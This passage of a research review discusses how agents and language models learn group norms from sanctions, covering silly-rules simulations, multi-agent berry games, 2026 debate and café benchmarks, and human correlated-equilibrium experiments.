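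Silly rules let the shaken member gather more evidence with little at stake. The model adds silly-rule interactions between the important ones. If nine interactions in ten involve a silly rule, she will see about nine more bystanders before her next important interaction. If six of them are punishers, her estimate will return to 7.2/12 = 0.6.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated 1,000 groups in each condition. When 60% of members were punishers but members' beliefs were uncertain, about three-quarters of the groups in which silly rules governed 90% of interactions survived for 250 time steps, with an average of 50 members left. Where silly rules were rarer, the groups that survived lost most of their members before they stabilized. When only 40% were punishers, too few to make the group worth staying in, groups with many silly rules collapsed sooner. The researchers count this as an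 advantage too, because members learned faster that the group wasn't worth staying in and left.

These benefits depend on punishers losing only a little payoff each time they signal that they will punish, which they do in every interaction. When 60% of members are punishers, a member gains 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average as the victim in an important interaction. She is the victim half the time, so she gains 0.1 per important interaction. If nine interactions in ten are silly, a punisher signals ten times for each gain of 0.1, so she breaks even at a loss of 0.01 per signal. In stable groups, where members learned nothing new from silly rules, the researchers found that a loss of 0.02 per signal made groups with many silly rules collapse quickly, while groups with the fewest held together.

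The argument about newcomers makes the strong assumption that the same people enforce both kinds of rule. In the model, anyone who punishes violations punishes all of them. In a real village, people might scold someone for going bareheaded but ignore a theft. A newcomer who had seen only the scolding would then wrongly expect protection from thieves.

The model has no rival chiefs, but its logic suggests how a newcomer could learn which chief's rules the villagers enforce. Suppose Chief A requires straw hats and Chief B forbids them. The newcomer can find out by walking through the village in a hat, without risking a harvest. This works only if the villagers follow the same chief on hats and on crops.

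Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an AI system that treated all rules alike could make two mistakes. It might expect dress codes to be as uniform across countries as rules against speeding. When it couldn't comply with every rule, it might cut back equally on important and silly ones instead of giving up the silly ones first. They also consider a human group joined by many machines that never enforce its silly rules. People would see fewer useful reactions to rule-breaking and might find it harder to tell whether anyone still enforced the important rules.

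Later researchers have used silly rules mainly for another purpose. Wynn and colleagues cite this line of work but use silly norms as unfamiliar test material. They don't examine whether harmless rules help members judge how stable their group is.

### A rule on display

*Altared Environments* (2024) adds an institution that agents can see, an altar at the centre of the map. The altar is a three-by-three square of tiles that shows the approved berry colour. An agent that steps on it stores the image in a memory slot, which is empty until then. Of these simulations, this one is the closest to the orchard, because a public source declares what is punishable and ordinary agents do the punishing.

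Sixteen agents play the three-colour berry game. Eight prefer red and eight prefer green, and each earns 2 points for a berry of its preferred colour and 1 for any other. An agent takes on the colour of the berry it last planted, but may turn grey after eating and stay grey until it plants again. Others can therefore see what an agent has been planting, or that it may not have been planting at all. An agent zapped with the beam loses 10 points in every condition. The conditions differ in what the zapper receives and what the agents can see.

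| Condition | What agents can see of the rule | Zapper's payoff for hitting a red agent | Zapper's payoff for hitting any other agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free sanctioning | There is no rule | 0 | 0 |
| Hidden rule | Nothing | −10 | +10 |
| Altar | The colour red, once they visit the altar | −10 | +10 |

An agent that fires at a proper target gains 10 points because it loses 10 for firing and receives 20 for choosing correctly. The rule requires agents to plant red berries, so planting another colour or not planting at all violates it. Nothing links the altar to the payoffs in advance, so the agents have to learn that they shouldn't punish others for planting the displayed colour.

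With free sanctioning, no colour spread. Under both the hidden and the displayed rule, trained agents had turned more than 95% of the field red by the middle of an episode. The altar group needed less training to reach this result. By iteration 400, most of its members had stopped free-riding or planting other colours, while several in the hidden-rule group still did one or the other. The altar group also earned more throughout training.

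Agents in both groups learned not to zap red agents, but correct punishments became more common during training in the altar group, while agents under the hidden rule largely stopped punishing. *Altared Environments* interprets the continued punishment as a benefit, because agents may stop planting once the field is red and others have to discourage that.

The altar group scored higher even though it carried out more correct punishments, each of which lowers a group's score. The score subtracts the 10 points that each target lost, which is the value of five to ten berries, but leaves out whatever zappers gained or lost by zapping. The altar group therefore probably ate considerably more than the other group, unless the other group lost a lot through wrongful punishments.

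But some of the rise in correct punishments may have come from agents targeting grey neighbours for points. Even an agent that has consistently planted red can turn grey by eating a berry, and anyone can then zap it for a net gain of 10, the same as the reward for eating five favourite berries. To separate the two explanations, the researchers could have counted how often the targets had recently planted red.

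A bigger difficulty is that the altar shows red in every episode, and red is also the rule in every episode of the hidden condition. An agent can learn "zap anyone who isn't red" from its rewards alone and then has nothing to gain from reading the altar. The memory slot is either empty or red, so it can record whether the agent has visited the altar yet but not which of several rules applies. The study's conjecture is that agents did better because they connected the displayed colour with the rewards. That may be right, but results from a constant display can't show that they understood it as a message.

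The altar may also have helped by drawing agents to the middle of the map, or its colour may have made red more prominent. Köster, McKee and colleagues found that, among four equal groups, the berry colour the researchers made brightest was the one that spread. A blank altar would have tested for an effect of location. An altar that showed green while the payoffs still favoured red would have tested whether agents followed the display or the rewards.

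The result could also be due to chance, since the study doesn't give the number of training runs. Reinforcement learners often reach different outcomes from different random starting points, so a gap between two curves is weak evidence if each comes from a single run. *Altared Environments* is an anonymous conference submission marked as preliminary work, and it does not seem to have appeared in a journal or in the conference's main proceedings.

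The study also doesn't test whether agents can decide which institution to trust, because there is only one altar and it is always right. A learner that believed every display would do as well as one that checked displays against punishments. The paper lists changing messages and several conflicting or unreliable institutions as future work.

### Learning the norm from public punishment

Agents can also jointly enforce a norm the designer didn't choose. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues give each agent a way to learn what the group punishes and an incentive to punish the same things. Which colour the group approves depends on what happens during training.

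An agent can punish any other agent within range. Each time it has this opportunity, the simulation records what it saw and whether it punished, and shares the record with all agents. The researchers compare this to gossip, or to a database of honking that all self-driving cars could read. Each agent uses the records to train its own *classifier*, a neural network that estimates from a scene whether the group would punish the agent in view.

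The classifier then affects the agent's rewards. Let Ψ be its output for the current scene, between 0 and 1. An agent that fires receives

- a bonus of *α* if Ψ is at least 0.5,
- a penalty of *β* if Ψ is below 0.5.

An agent that does not punish receives neither the reward *α* nor the penalty *β*. In the main experiments *β* is twice *α*, so an agent loses more by punishing against the group's pattern than it gains by punishing with it. These rewards and penalties are internal to the agent, and the measure of group performance excludes them.

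The result is a "bandwagon effect". Early in training, agents fire roughly at random and by chance hit some kinds of agent slightly more often than others. The classifiers learn this difference, and the bonus encourages all agents to fire at the same targets, so the pattern is stronger in the next batch of records.

A very small difference is enough because of how the classifiers learn. Agents pass up most opportunities to punish, so a classifier trained on the raw records could usually be right by always predicting approval. To prevent this, the researchers gave punished and unpunished scenes equal weight in training. Suppose that agents fire at 3% of opportunities, and that blue planters appear in 30% of the scenes where someone fires but only 20% of the others. Agents then fire at blue planters about 4% of the time, compared with 3% overall. Yet with equal weights the classifier's output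 is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.2) = 0.6, which is above the threshold, so every agent earns a bonus for firing at a blue planter at every opportunity.

Vinitsky and colleagues ran the three-colour berry game 20 times with sixteen agents. They also ran another game ten times. In that game, a river has two kinds of pollution, and apples grow only if the group concentrates on cleaning up one of them. In both games, groups with classifiers coordinated better and earned more than groups of ordinary learners. In the berry game, the leading colour covered more than half of the field on average.

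Free-riders and agents that planted the wrong colour became more likely to be zapped than agents that planted the leading colour, so switching to that colour was a way to avoid punishment. The total number of zaps stayed about the same in the berry game and rose in the pollution game, so the gains did not come from less fighting.

Results varied widely between runs, which the averages don't show. Some groups settled on blue, which no agent preferred. If agents happen to plant blue early on and punish free-riders, the classifiers learn to approve of planting blue and the pattern reinforces itself. According to the earlier table, such a group still does better than one that splits the field between red and green, but its members earn only 1 point per berry, whereas a red or green field would give half of them 2. The researchers acknowledge that there could be games where this kind of agent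 would settle only on harmful or unfair norms.

Further tests of how much the method depends on its setting all used the pollution game, with ten runs each. Agents that learned only from punishments they had observed themselves did better than ordinary learners but not as well as agents with the public record. Making the bonus and penalty equal, at 0.9 each, reduced earnings only slightly.

In the main experiments, the researchers stopped updating the classifiers after 50 million steps. When they let the classifiers keep learning, the group's earnings rose sharply and then fell. The researchers weren't sure why, but they suggest two explanations. Agents may have kept punishing cooperative neighbours by accident after most free-riding had ended, so that the classifiers learned to classify cooperation as an offence. Or the classifiers may have forgotten offences that agents no longer committed,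 after which the offences came back.

The second explanation is a version of the obedient village's problem, in which people behave so well that there are few punishments to learn from. Bayesian norm inference partly avoids this problem because it also learns from compliance.

### When a visible institution should do better

A chief or an altar ought to be most useful where records of punishment are least informative, such as in a group whose members rarely see anyone punished. Vinitsky and colleagues' agents pooled what they saw, so their training data could include up to 1,600 opportunities to punish from every 100 steps. An agent on its own sees far fewer, and agents performed worse in the test with private observations. An agent can read an altar in one visit, however rarely anyone is punished.

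If the rule changed, classifiers that had stopped learning would keep enforcing the old rule indefinitely, and those still learning would need new punishments before they could learn the new one.

The scoring in *Altared Environments* shows how many points agents might lose that way. If the approved colour changed every episode and nobody could see it, an agent could test a colour by zapping someone who had planted it. With three equally likely colours, the zapper would gain an average of (2/3 × 10) − (1/3 × 10) = 3.3 points, so every agent would have a reason to try it. But if all sixteen did so once, their targets would lose 160 points, the value of 80 to 160 berries. With an altar, an agent could learn the colour just by walking to the middle of the map.

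A visible institution can also declare rules that observers could not learn from what they see. The classifiers in Vinitsky and colleagues' study use a single image, which works because agents change colour according to what they last did. A chief could announce a rule against planting the same spot twice, but the classifiers could not learn it because the image does not show what happened there before.

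The advantage disappears if nobody enforces what the institution declares. Drivers who trust a posted speed limit will misjudge a road where the police stop only people going much faster, and a record of who got tickets would guide them better than the sign. An agent with both should use the record to decide how far to trust the sign, then rely on the sign where the record has few cases. The weighted majority algorithm was meant to do this in the orchard.

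None of these simulations tests the comparison. *Altared Environments* compares an altar that displays the rule with a hidden rule, but its agents have no shared record of punishments, and its rule never changes. Vinitsky and colleagues vary how many punishments agents can see, but give them no institution to consult. The newer test by Li and colleagues has fixed norms and public sanctions, but leaves out the conditions in which an institution should matter most.

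An experiment could combine the two designs by giving some groups an altar, some a public record of punishments and some both, then varying how many punishments agents can see and how often the rule changes. If the reasoning above is right, the altar should add little when punishments are plentiful and the rule is stable, but a lot when punishments are scarce or the rule changes every episode. Adding a second altar that shows a different colour and has no effect on the payoffs would also test whether agents can learn which altar to trust. As in the orchard, both displays would have to change often enough that agents couldn't memorise a colour.

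## Tests of 2026 language models entering communities with unknown norms

In 2026, two teams tested whether language models could pick up a new community's norms, using norms invented for the tests. Wynn and colleagues had models join a written debate, and Li and colleagues had them walk around a simulated café. The models often failed in both settings, though they ought to learn norms much faster than the reinforcement learners in the berry game, which start from scratch. The teams disagree about whether a language model can tell a norm from a habit that nobody enforces.

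### A debate in which the members go silent

In the debate, three language models answer 50 hard multiple-choice questions. The two established members run on GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, and the newcomer runs on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google. For each question, the debaters write a first answer and then revise it over three rounds while reading one another's reasoning. The newcomer gets more questions right when it can read what the others wrote.

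The members share their reasoning only with a newcomer that follows their norm. Suppose the norm is that every message must contain a dagger symbol. If the newcomer's last message had no dagger, each member replies only "No response." This sanction reveals much less about the norm than the rebukes in the orchard. Wynn and colleagues chose it because people often punish others by going quiet or leaving them out without saying why.

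Of the 48 norms, 38 come from a test of how well models follow written instructions. These include starting with "Great question!", staying under 30 words and using the word "true" exactly twice. The other ten involve made-up words, such as "drendal" instead of "and". The newcomer mostly watches during the early questions and takes part more as the debates go on.

The simplest newcomer had only a memory of its last ten debates. It largely failed to follow the norms, even when it ran on Claude Sonnet, a much more capable model from Anthropic. Its accuracy on the questions stayed below 30%. Wynn and colleagues conclude that a newcomer needs a normative module because memory isn't enough.

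The prompts suggest a simpler explanation for at least part of the memory-only newcomer's failure. Its instructions never mention that the community has a norm. They tell it to find constructive ways to restart the discussion if the others won't engage, which a model could reasonably take as advice to be friendlier. The modules' prompts either describe a hidden convention or tell the model to imitate the members. Adding one sentence about a hidden norm to the memory-only prompt would show how much of the modules' advantage comes from the hint.

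### Four designs for a normative module

Each module rewrites the newcomer's draft before the members read it. The designs differ mainly in the evidence they use.

| Module | Evidence | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Direct edit | Members' past messages | Rewrites the draft to match them, without stating a rule |
| Infer then edit | Members' past messages | States the norm in a sentence or two, then applies it |
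| Contrastive | Members' messages, and newcomer messages that met with silence | Looks for a rule that separates the two sets, then applies it |
| Theory of mind | Members' and newcomer's messages, plus notes on what each debater seems to believe the norm is | Revises its guess after each debate, then applies it |

Wynn and colleagues ran these modules on GPT-5 nano, Alibaba's Qwen3 8B and Gemma 4 31B, a larger and newer Google model. Averaged over norms and modules, Gemma 4 31B followed the norm about 69% of the time, compared with 36% for Qwen3 8B and 35% for GPT-5 nano.

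Direct edit was the strongest design, at 61%, although it never infers the rule. Infer then edit reached 63% with Gemma 4 31B but only 12% with GPT-5 nano and 6% with Qwen3 8B. If the model infers the wrong rule, it applies that rule to every message. Adding an extra layer of reasoning about other agents' beliefs to the theory-of-mind module raised its score on six sample norms from 20.0% to 21.1%, a difference far too small to be meaningful with so few norms.

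The models did best at adding a symbol or a fixed phrase, which they did about 61% of the time. When a word had to appear an exact number of times, they succeeded only 17% of the time. Some of these failures may be mistakes in counting rather than in learning the norm. Telling the newcomer the norm outright would show how often it miscounts. The wording of a norm also mattered in ways that are hard to explain. With direct edit, Qwen3 8B opened its messages with "gramblix" 62% of the time when that was the norm, but with "zorbax" less than 2% of the time when that was the norm.

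Two of the prompts hindered the modules that used them. The contrastive module's editing prompt allows only plain text with "no special characters", but 17 of the 48 norms require a symbol or an emoji. This may be one reason the module scored exactly zero on many norms. The theory-of-mind prompt tells the model to ignore differences in message length, but two norms limit messages to 30 or 50 words. The same prompt tells the model to look for small symbols, which helps with the most common kind of norm.

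The exact percentages are also uncertain. Wynn and colleagues' written analysis gives 79% for the check-mark norm, while their table of results gives about 55%. The table also covers 71 norms instead of 48, and the models scored close to zero on most of the extra ones. In both the analysis and the table, the models generally find simple insertions easy and exact counts hard.

### Copying habits that nobody enforces

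To test whether the modules had learned norms or were just imitating, Wynn and colleagues gave individual members harmless habits. In one community, the norm was to include a lightning symbol. Members also had the habits of adding a star and using the word "side" and the made-up word "velmish", but nobody went silent if a message lacked these.

A careful observer could tell the norm from the habits by comparing members. If a member never adds a star and still gets full replies, the star can't be compulsory. The modules mostly failed to draw that conclusion. Pairs of module and model that followed the norm better also copied the habits more, and many pairs copied habits more often than they followed the norm. The contrastive and theory-of-mind modules, which take members' silences into account, copied habits somewhat less.

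The rules that the modules wrote show the same confusion. In the lightning community, the theory-of-mind module's rules correctly required the lightning symbol, but they also required the star and both words and gave each an invented purpose, such as using stars for secondary points in a list. In another community, where the norm was a star, the contrastive module's rules required the word "velmish" in every message and omitted the star.

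Psychologists call this kind of copying *over-imitation*. Children also do it, often copying pointless actions because they infer that the actions are norms.

Some of the copying rates may look worse than they are, because Wynn and colleagues count over-imitation whenever the newcomer copies *any* of the habits, but there is only one norm to follow. If a newcomer independently copies each thing it sees half the time, then with one norm and three habits it will follow the norm 50% of the time and copy at least one habit 1 − (1/2)³ = 87.5% of the time. The word "side" also appears in ordinary English, so a newcomer can use it by accident. The written rules are better evidence of confusion, because a model doesn't accidentally write that a star is compulsory.

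Copying can also be a sensible precaution. Suppose that reading the others' reasoning is worth 10 to the newcomer, and that there is a 5% chance that the members insist on stars. Adding a star then has an expected value of 0.5 and takes almost no effort. Once the newcomer copies everything, the members start replying, but the newcomer can't tell from their replies which part of the message they cared about. It could find out whether the star matters by leaving it out for a round, though the members might not reply. None of the four modules plans such a test.

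### When copying uses up the answer

Wynn and colleagues then made copying use up much of the newcomer's space to answer. They limited its messages to 200 words, told both the newcomer and the module about the limit, and gave the members long-winded habits, such as opening with a fourteen-line sonnet or writing a full set of alliterative sentences from A to Z before answering. They cite an earlier experiment in which preschool children copied fewer pointless actions when copying had a downside for them. A newcomer that copied only as a precaution should likewise have skipped the long-winded habits.

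Accuracy and norm-following fell steeply for nearly every module and model. Gemma 4 31B, the strongest model, dropped by more than 50% on both measures, whichever module it powered. Wynn and colleagues conclude that the models kept copying until they had no room left for the answer and the norm.

That explanation is plausible, especially as the modules and models that had copied most before tended to lose most. But the copying is inferred from the drop in scores. The sonnets also lengthened the transcripts that the modules had to read, which could have made a small symbol harder to notice. And several of the ten habits, such as numbered steps or bulleted reasoning, are common ways to answer an exam question, so a model might use them without imitating anyone. Keeping the long habits but lifting the word limit would help to separate these explanations. If norm-following recovered, the limit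 caused the drop, and if it stayed low, the longer transcripts probably did.

### Learning the rules of a café

In Li and colleagues' NormGym, the newcomer moves around a grid that represents a café to complete a simple errand, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. Five to nine scripted agents run their own errands. All but one follow a hidden norm, and the other ignores it, so the newcomer can see another agent break the norm and receive a sanction, which appears as a red cross beside the offender for one step.

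At every step the model picks a move and writes down its best guess at the norm. After 200 steps the guess is final, and the newcomer has to use it on three new visits to the café and three visits to somewhere else, such as a library or a bank. Li and colleagues arranged these visits so that the shortest route always breaks the norm. A visit counts as a *joint success* only if the newcomer finishes the errand without any violations, so standing still also fails.

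The table gives joint success in the café for the three strongest models, which come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

| Family of norms | Example | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access (12 norms) | Leave only by the left door | 69.4% | 69.4% | 36.1% |
| Procedure (11) | Move only on even-numbered turns | 48.5% | 45.5% | 0.0% |
| Coordination (16) | Queue in a zigzag | 66.7% | 20.8% | 37.5% |
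| Allocation (11) | Sit in the area for your shirt colour | 30.3% | 48.5% | 15.2% |
| All 50 norms | | 55.3% | 44.0% | 24.0% |

When the researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol the norm, its joint success rose from 44.0% to 90.7%, so most of its failures came from not having worked out the norm rather than from disobeying a rule it knew. The errands were not the main obstacle either, since Claude Opus 5 scored 95.7% on them when violations didn't count. In unfamiliar places, Opus 5 still scored 51.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol 40.7%, so what they had learned was not tied to the café's layout.

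The three models' scores span more than 30 percentage points, so a newer model could score quite differently. Four small open models scored between 0% and 3.3%. Reinforcement learners trained separately on each norm reached at most 12.7%, partly because they chose to wait on about 55% of steps. Waiting is fairly safe when the penalty for one violation is as large as the reward for the whole errand.

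Li and colleagues also report 88.0% joint success for people, counting only the best performance on each norm. They tested 50 people on two norms each, using 25 of the norms, so about four people attempted each one. If each person had a 41% chance of passing, the best of four would pass 88% of the time, because 1 − 0.59⁴ ≈ 0.88. The figure shows that people can learn most of these norms, but not that a typical person does better than Claude Opus 5.

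### Whose sanctions the models learn from

The stronger models' guesses improved quickly over the first 50 steps but little after that, even though the models kept breaking the norm and receiving sanctions. They learned most from their own violations, less from seeing others break the norm, and hardly anything from watching others behave acceptably. GPT-5.6 Sol graded all these guesses, including its own, and human raters agreed with about 70% of its grades in a sample of 300.

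In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol concluded that nobody may move within six squares of someone from another social group. Over the next 56 steps, other agents made 173 such moves without a sanction. The model kept its theory until one of its own moves received a red cross.

A single unpunished move should have made it doubt the theory. Even if the café punished only half of all violations, the chance of seeing 173 unpunished violations in a row would be about 1 in 10⁵². The Bayesian learner described earlier would have dropped the theory almost at once. When asked, most human participants said they had relied mainly on watching others, or equally on watching others and on their own violations.

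But the way Li and colleagues presented the evidence may have contributed to the difference. The prompt told the model in words when it had received a sanction, and its memory recorded up to five of its older violations. Other agents' sanctions appeared only as red crosses in the picture. The model's memory listed where those agents had stood but not whether they had received a sanction, so if the model overlooked a cross or left it out of its own notes, it couldn't look it up later. The result may therefore partly reflect the model's failure to notice or record other agents' sanctions.

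That explanation doesn't fully account for the 173 ignored moves, since the memory contained the other agents' positions. But the model still had to read each agent's group from the colour of its shirt and notice that no cross had appeared. Recording everyone's sanctions in the same words would make the comparison fairer.

### Training a small model to learn norms

Li and colleagues also fine-tuned (trained further) Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model that can read images, on 33 norms and tested it on the other 17. The exercises were choosing the right norm from a list, choosing a permitted move, and judging whether another agent's move broke the norm. Combining the last two exercises gave the best result, raising joint success in the café from 0% to 13.7%.

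The trained model succeeded in seven of 51 test visits. Some of the improvement may have come from moving around better, because its score on the errands alone also rose, from 23.5% to 44.1%. A version trained only to judge other agents' moves learned that exercise, improving from 53% accuracy to 80%, but its joint success in the café stayed at 0%. After every form of training, the models' guesses still barely changed when another agent received a sanction.

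The result suggests that a model can become good at judging a move when asked without becoming good at learning from what it sees. It doesn't rule out training as a solution, since Li and colleagues fine-tuned only a small model and none of the stronger ones.

### Why the studies disagree about copying

To check for imitation, Li and colleagues gave all the background agents a habit that nobody enforced and retested GPT-5.6 Sol on eight norms. It kept its perfect score on six and never named the habit as the norm. This result seems to contradict the indiscriminate copying that Wynn and colleagues describe, though the tests were very different.

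| | Debate | Café |
|---|---|---|
| Model that infers the norm | GPT-5 nano, Qwen3 8B or Gemma 4 31B | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Who has the habit | Individual members | All background agents |
| Cost of copying | Almost none, except in the test with the word limit | Slower progress, or leaving by the wrong door |
| What counts as copying | The habit appears in the newcomer's message | The model names the habit as the norm |

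The choice of norms favoured GPT-5.6 Sol. Li and colleagues picked eight norms that it had already solved perfectly, so it had little reason to look for another pattern. An irrelevant habit would be more likely to mislead the model on norms it was still unsure about, which included many of the other 42. None of the eight was a queueing norm, the family on which it did worst.

The scoring could also miss copying. For some norms, the background agents habitually paused after every move. A newcomer that copied them would take longer but could still finish within the 100 steps allowed, without a violation, and get a perfect score. For other norms, all the background agents left by the same door. The newcomer's errand already specified a door, so copying the others could mean failing the errand. Adding an unnecessary star in a debate doesn't create this conflict.

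Performance fell on two norms, both of which banned a door, and the habit may have contributed. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol took the other agents' pauses as evidence of a norm of queueing and giving way, rather than as the norm itself, and missed the ban. Some decline was also likely by chance, because the norms were chosen for their perfect scores, which could only stay the same or fall on a second run. Repeating the eight tests without the habit would show how much of the drop was due to chance.

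The models' written guesses in the main experiment make the two studies' findings more similar. Li and colleagues split each final guess into separate rules and found that 43% of Claude Opus 5's rules were spurious, meaning neither part of the norm nor implied by it. In one case, Claude described the required queue correctly but added an exit route and several no-go areas that nobody enforced. GPT-5.6 Sol stated fewer rules, and about a third of them were at least partly right.

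This is much like the debater who has learned about the lightning symbol but insists on stars as well. Even strong models add rules that the community doesn't have. An extra rule about no-go areas often doesn't stop the newcomer from finishing its errand, so NormGym's score ignores it, while the debate's score counts every unnecessary star. A good part of the disagreement therefore seems to come from how the teams kept score.

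It is unclear how much a more capable model would reduce the copying. GPT-5.6 Sol is far more capable than the models used as modules in the debate, which could explain its better result. But within the debate, the models that followed the norm best also copied the most. The most direct test would be to run GPT-5.6 Sol as a module in the debate, with the same stars and made-up words.

### Appropriate behaviour as pattern completion

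Wynn and colleagues contrast imitation with normative competence. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) treat the two as much more alike in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*. They propose that people act by completing patterns, much as a language model continues a text. In their account, a person in effect asks, "What does a person such as I do in a situation such as this?" and answers from memory and culture, without calculating rewards.

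According to this theory, a villager who remembers everyone picking apples will tend to pick apples, and would be more likely to pick plums if she remembered everyone picking plums instead. Behaviour that people repeat because of such precedents is a *convention*. It becomes a norm when even strangers also share a convention of approving of it or disapproving of the alternative. Sanctions matter mainly as information. A villager who hears that a neighbour was scolded for picking plums becomes less likely to pick them, even though nobody has punished her.

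The over-imitating debater is sensitive to precedent but not sensitive enough to sanctions, so it picks up conventions easily but has trouble telling which of them are norms. A model that works by pattern completion could in principle pass both tests if it gave sanctions enough weight. The results are therefore direct evidence of a flaw in how current models use sanctions, but only indirect evidence against the idea that appropriate behaviour is pattern completion.

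The results are a bigger problem for one of the theory's predictions. Leibo and colleagues conjecture that newcomers will adopt a population's existing norms, and expect them to do so by observing sanctions. In the café, the language models learned little from observing other agents' sanctions. Under the theory, a behaviour also becomes more likely as the share of precedents for it grows, so a norm that both debaters follow should influence a module more than a habit that only one of them has. But many modules copied habits more often than they followed the norm, though this may be because any copied habit was counted.

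Leibo and colleagues could reply that the tests were too short. In their theory, people also learn slowly, as repeated experiences turn into automatic behaviour, a process they compare to fine-tuning a model. The newcomer in the café had 200 steps and a detailed memory of only the last ten. The fine-tuning experiment doesn't answer this objection, because it trained the model briefly on many norms rather than on long experience of a single community.

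The theory also applies to people, and the people in the café said they learned a good deal from watching others. If those reports are accurate, they support the conjecture about newcomers. They would also suggest that current language models are a poor substitute for people in simulations of how norms spread, one of the uses Leibo and colleagues have in mind.

### What this means for choosing between chiefs

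The debate and the café both measure a model's ability to learn what a group enforces from how its members treat one another. Neither has a chief, but choosing between chiefs usually depends on this ability.

A newcomer that learns only from the scoldings it receives can still find the authoritative chief, but it may need more of them when there are more chiefs. A newcomer that also learns from the scoldings others receive can avoid many of its own.

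Ignoring unpunished behaviour would also harm the newcomer. Suppose it wrongly believes that the village obeys Chief A, who has called for plums. Forty villagers bring back apples, as Chief B told them to, and nobody complains. Each basket of apples is evidence against Chief A, but a newcomer that reasoned as GPT-5.6 Sol did about the 173 moves would go on trusting him until somebody scolded it for picking plums.

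Over-imitation could cause a different mistake. One elderly villager might bow to Chief A every morning out of politeness, but nobody else does. A newcomer that treats every habit as compulsory might start bowing too and conclude that the village enforces Chief A's announcements.

A reliable institution could make the newcomer's task much easier. GPT-5.6 Sol did more than twice as well when it was told the norm as when it had to find it. A chief who announces the enforced rule provides the same help, and the newcomer then only has to work out which of a few announcements to believe. This is easier than coming up with the right rule, though it can still be hard for a weak model. Li and colleagues' small model picked the right norm from a list 17% of the time before training and 47% afterwards.

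Researchers could test this in the café with two notice boards that display different rules, with the other agents following and enforcing the rules on only one board. As in the proposed test with two altars, the displayed rules would have to keep changing. The researchers could first have the newcomer watch without moving, so that it could learn only from other agents' sanctions and compliance, and then see which board it followed. Some runs could show the sanctions only as red crosses, while others also recorded them in words. Comparing these runs would show whether the models fail to notice other agents' punishments or fail to learn from them.

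## Experiments in which the other participants can change their behaviour

In the orchard, debate and café experiments, the language-model newcomer joined a group whose rule could not change. If the other participants can adapt too, a newcomer who has correctly picked out Chief A still has to guess whether they will obey him, and they have to make the same guess about the newcomer. Economists have studied this situation by giving two players recommendations and observing whether they follow them. The players cannot punish each other, so these experiments test whether an announcement can coordinate what people do, but not whether it can coordinate what they criticise.

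### Playing against people and against robots

Cason and Sharma (2007), in *Recommended play and correlated equilibria*, used a hawk–dove game, in which each of two players either presses a claim or gives way. Each player wants to press while the other gives way, but both do badly if both press. Duffy and Feltovich (2010), in *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad*, report the payoffs as follows, with Player 1's first.

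| | Player 2 gives way | Player 2 presses |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 gives way** | 39, 39 | 9, 48 |
| **Player 1 presses** | 48, 9 | 3, 3 |

Before each choice, the experimenters privately recommended an action to each player. 75% of the time, they told one player to press and the other to give way, with each player equally likely to be the one told to press. The rest of the time, they told both to give way. If both players always obeyed, they would average 31.125 each, compared with 28.5 if they took turns pressing. The recommendations form a correlated equilibrium, so neither player can gain by disobeying while the other obeys.

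A player who is told to press knows that the other has been told to give way. If he obeys, she earns 48 by pressing and 39 by giving way. If he presses instead, she earns 3 by pressing and 9 by giving way. Pressing is therefore the better choice as long as she thinks he is more than 40% likely to obey.

When people played other people, they followed the recommendations roughly 80% of the time. If they followed recommendations to press and to give way equally often, a player who was told to press would have averaged 39 by pressing and 33 by giving way. So refusing to press was usually a mistake, at least for someone who cared only about money.

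But people might refuse because they doubt that the other player will obey, or because they don't want to leave the other player with only 9. Cason and Sharma separated these reasons by having people play against robots that always followed the recommendations they were given. Playing a robot removes the doubt, but it also removes the person who would lose out, so in a further condition another human received the robot's earnings. People played the correlated equilibrium against robots in both conditions. Cason and Sharma conclude that players who had refused to follow a recommendation from the experimenters did so because they were unsure what the other person would do, not because they were being generous.

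The robots closely resemble the scripted villagers. On this evidence, scripting the villagers makes the newcomer's task easier by removing a doubt that kept some people from following advice that would have benefited them.

A later experiment did not find the same effect. Aldama, Draganoff and Pahwa (2025), in *An experiment in the role of identity in fostering coordination*, recruited 838 people online to play a similar game once. Some played against a computer that always followed its recommendation. Others played against a person who shared their taste in painters, a person who didn't, or a person they knew nothing about. About three-quarters of participants followed their recommendation in every condition. The rate was 75% against an unknown person and 71% against the computer, a difference that could be due to chance.

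People were much more willing to follow an instruction to give way than an instruction to press. By the study's estimates, only about half of those told to press when playing against the computer did so, although pressing was certain to earn them 50 points and giving way only 40. Nobody else stood to lose points, so concern for the other player probably doesn't explain their reluctance.

Aldama and colleagues suggest that some participants may not have understood the computer's behaviour, or not believed what they were told about it. They also point out that following the advice was already the better choice if the other player was more than 50% likely to obey. Most people may have been that confident about a stranger, which would leave little room for the computer to raise compliance. The single round may also matter, because participants never saw the computer behave as described. A newcomer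 in a scripted village sees the villagers obey day after day, which may be more convincing than written instructions.

### Good and bad advice

Cason and Sharma's recommendations would have made both players better off, so people might have followed them because they liked the outcome. Duffy and Feltovich tested this by varying the quality of the advice. Their 192 participants played a hawk–dove game for 40 rounds against changing partners and received recommendations in half of the rounds. Each player earned 7 if both gave way and 0 if both pressed. If only one pressed, that player earned 9 and the other earned 3. The experimenters announced how often they would recommend each outcome and told players they could ignore the advice.

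The last column of the table shows how often players would have appeared to comply if they had ignored the advice and pressed 40% of the time, which is the game's equilibrium without recommendations.

| Name of the advice | How often the advice tells both to give way, one to press, both to press | Average payoff if both always obey | Share of advice that players followed | Share expected if players ignored it |
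|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 33%, 67%, 0% | 6.33 | 73% | 53% |
| Nash | 0%, 100%, 0% | 6 | 67% | 50% |
| Bad | 0%, 80%, 20% | 4.8 | 54% | 48% |
| Very good | 80%, 20%, 0% | 6.8 | 60% | 58% |

The "very good" advice would have given the highest payoffs, but it is not a correlated equilibrium. A player who is told to give way knows that the other player has probably received the same advice. If the other player obeys, she averages 8 by pressing and about 6.6 by giving way. Players followed this advice little more often than expected by chance, and only 51% of the time in the last five rounds, so they evidently weren't obeying just to please the experimenters.

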